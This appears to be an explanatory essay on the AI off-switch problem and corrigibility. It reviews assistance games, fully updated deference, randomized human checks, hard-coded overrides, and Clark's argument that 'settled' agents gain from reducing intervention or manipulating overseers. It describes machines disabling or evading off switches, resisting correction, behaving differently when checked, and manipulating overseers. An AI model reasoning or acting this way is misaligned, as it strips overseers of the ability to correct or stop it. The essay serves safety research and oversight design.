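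The faulty machine is still uncertain about the person, but it rates the risky action higher either way, so no order can change what it does. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than anyone could gain in the other 95%. An off switch that the machine can ignore makes no difference.

Carey argues that the earlier theorems assume a correct model, while people want an off switch mainly for when the model is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the set-up more realistic by having the machine learn a person's utilities from stated preferences with ordinary machine-learning models. The machine's uncertainty then comes from the learning and is only as reliable as the learned model.

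### Fully updated deference

A machine with an accurate model has a reason to defer to people only while it can still learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, his organisation, to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The article gives the example of an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about their favourite colour. It would ask about the colour, but once it knew the answer, it would have no reason to let anyone stop it.

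Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine has other sources of information, it could disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and choose for itself without waiting for people to decide. In the earlier example, asking was worth 5.5. If the machine estimates that studying old records would reveal the right answer and reduce the payoff by 0.1, it expects 5.9 from bypassing the person. If the records are out of date and always favour acting, it actually gets −2.1.

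Making the machine's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. Once the machine has learned everything it can, it gains nothing more from people's answers. It averages over the remaining possibilities and pursues the result like a fixed goal. It may also resist a developer who tries to correct the way it learns, since by its current standards the corrected version would learn the wrong thing.

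Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. If it has learned the wrong thing, they say, developers should fix its starting assumptions or its learning rule. Critics largely agree, but they had hoped that deference would protect people if developers got the learning rule wrong. Uncertainty about the goal can't provide that protection, because the learning rule determines when the machine stops being uncertain.

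The critics' argument applies especially to drift, because a model trained on last year's judgements may have learned them perfectly and, by its own estimates, have every reason to stop collecting new ones.

### Asking more often than the model recommends

One repair is to give the machine a wider prior, so that it assigns meaningful probability to more possibilities and never becomes overconfident. In the example, capping its estimate of p at 0.97 would make it always ask, because it stops asking only when the estimate is above 0.975. The table compares this with other rules when the model's estimate of p is 0.99.

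| Rule | Average result if the model is right | Average result if the true chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 9.7 | −2.0 |
| Always ask | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Always ask, with people wrong 10% of the time | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Ask about a random 5% of decisions | 9.7 | −1.6 |

Always asking loses 0.3 when the model is right and gains 7.5 when it has drifted, so it is worthwhile if more than about 4% of the model's confident estimates have drifted this badly. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 18%. A developer can tell whether a system exceeds this threshold only by collecting human judgements on decisions where the model was confident.

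In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, machines produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when they had more actions to choose from. Milli and colleagues still recommend erring towards too many features in a model rather than too few. But a wider prior helps only if it includes whatever the developer has overlooked. Carey objects that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that computing with such broad uncertainty is intractable.

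A fixed schedule avoids this difficulty because the model doesn't determine when the machine asks. Asking about a random 5% of decisions hardly improves the average result in the table, but it can reveal that something is wrong. People would refuse 1% of the proposals if the model's estimate were right and 40% if the true chance were 0.6, so a refusal is 40 times as likely under drift. In the second case, the first refusal would come after about 50 decisions on average, and the machine would have carried out nearly all of these without asking.

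Milli and colleagues come closest in this literature with a method they call burn-in. The machine obeys its first ten orders while checking how often its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the machine keeps obeying. In their simulations, this protected people when the model lacked important features and did little harm when it didn't. But a check made only at the start can't detect drift that begins later, so a developer would have to repeat it. Milli and colleagues also suggest having the machine obey at random, with a probability that eventually falls to zero, but to guard against drift, that probability should stay above zero.

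Carey found a gap in the burn-in check. Suppose a machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. People choose the good action every time, which matches the label the machine predicted, so its predictions appear perfect. When it takes over, it performs the bad action. A scheduled question should therefore show people what the machine is about to do, or what it did, in enough detail to expose such confusions.

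A schedule that asks about a random 5% of actions would miss a single irreversible mistake 95% of the time. For actions such as deleting data or making large payments, a developer can require approval every time. This rule should depend on simple facts about the action, because a learned model of which actions are dangerous would be another proxy. The random draw for scheduled questions should come after the machine has chosen its action, so that the machine can't behave differently when it expects to be checked.

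### An override the model cannot outvote

People may also want to stop a machine that hasn't asked them anything. In Carey's example, the simplest fix is to hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action, and if the machine starts the risky one, the person shuts it down. This yields 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

The fix fails if the faulty machine can find a route around the point where the command works. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong, so it produces no value. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received should make it indifferent to shutdown, but it will then avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's computing resources.

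Carey concludes that the override should be a small, separate module with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or evade it and a small incentive to keep it, even if the reward function and the model are wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain type. It therefore proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. No estimate of the task's value, however large, can then outweigh the off switch. This protects people from drift in the task reward, but if the safety rewards rely on learned models,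 those models can drift too.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains why an agent might work against an override, whatever the agent's goal. Suppose overseers stop an agent in 5% of its tasks, and the agent believes that each stop wastes work worth 100. It then expects the override to lose it 5 per task on average. If it believes instead that half the stops waste that work and the other half prevent an error that would lose it 300, it expects to gain 5 per task. Clark calls an agent "settled" if it believes that human intervention neither reveals the right goal nor catches mistakes. A settled agent has an incentive to make intervention less likely, provided that doing so would lose it less than it saves. A drifted model of human values could make an agent settled if the model assigns high confidence to its own judgements.

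An agent that cares about human welfare may still have an incentive to manipulate its overseers, because few people hold the override. Clark estimates that around 20,000 people work at AI companies and their regulators, or 2.5 in every million worldwide. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare would give very little weight to the harm of manipulating such a small group. This argument assumes, among other things, that the manipulation harms only the overseers. Clark's suggested remedies include giving more people a share of the veto, making attempts to influence overseers disadvantageous to the agent and easy to detect, and treating the overseers' autonomy as a constraint that the agent may not trade away.

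Clark also gave the premises of the argument to eight recent AI models, without stating the conclusion. In most of their answers, six of them derived the incentive to reduce human intervention. Current models can therefore follow the reasoning, though this doesn't show that they act on it. Clark accepts that an agent's training seems to affect whether it becomes settled more than its capability does.

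An override that people can always use would let them stop some good actions by mistake, and it would let the toddler stop the car. Developers can limit these mistakes by choosing who holds the override, which doesn't require the machine to judge whether a particular command is wise.

### Learning preferences during operation

A system that keeps learning from people can ask about situations as they arise, so it is not subject to the theorem on fixed objectives in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. It still has to recognise which situations to ask about, and people's answers are less reliable evidence if the system has influenced them.

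To keep learning what people want, a machine has to assume that their preferences can change. In the standard off-switch game, preferences stay the same, so a machine that has asked enough questions can stop. Suppose the machine instead assumes a 1% chance each month that people turn against an action they have approved. With the costs in the earlier example, it asks again once the chance of harm passes 2.5%, after about two and a half months. The machine never becomes permanently certain, which partly answers the problem of fully updated deference.

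The assumed rate of change is another estimate that can be wrong. If it were set at 0.01% a month, the machine would wait about 21 years before asking again. Developers can estimate the rate by asking the same people the same questions at intervals. They should also set a maximum time between questions and prevent the machine from extending it.
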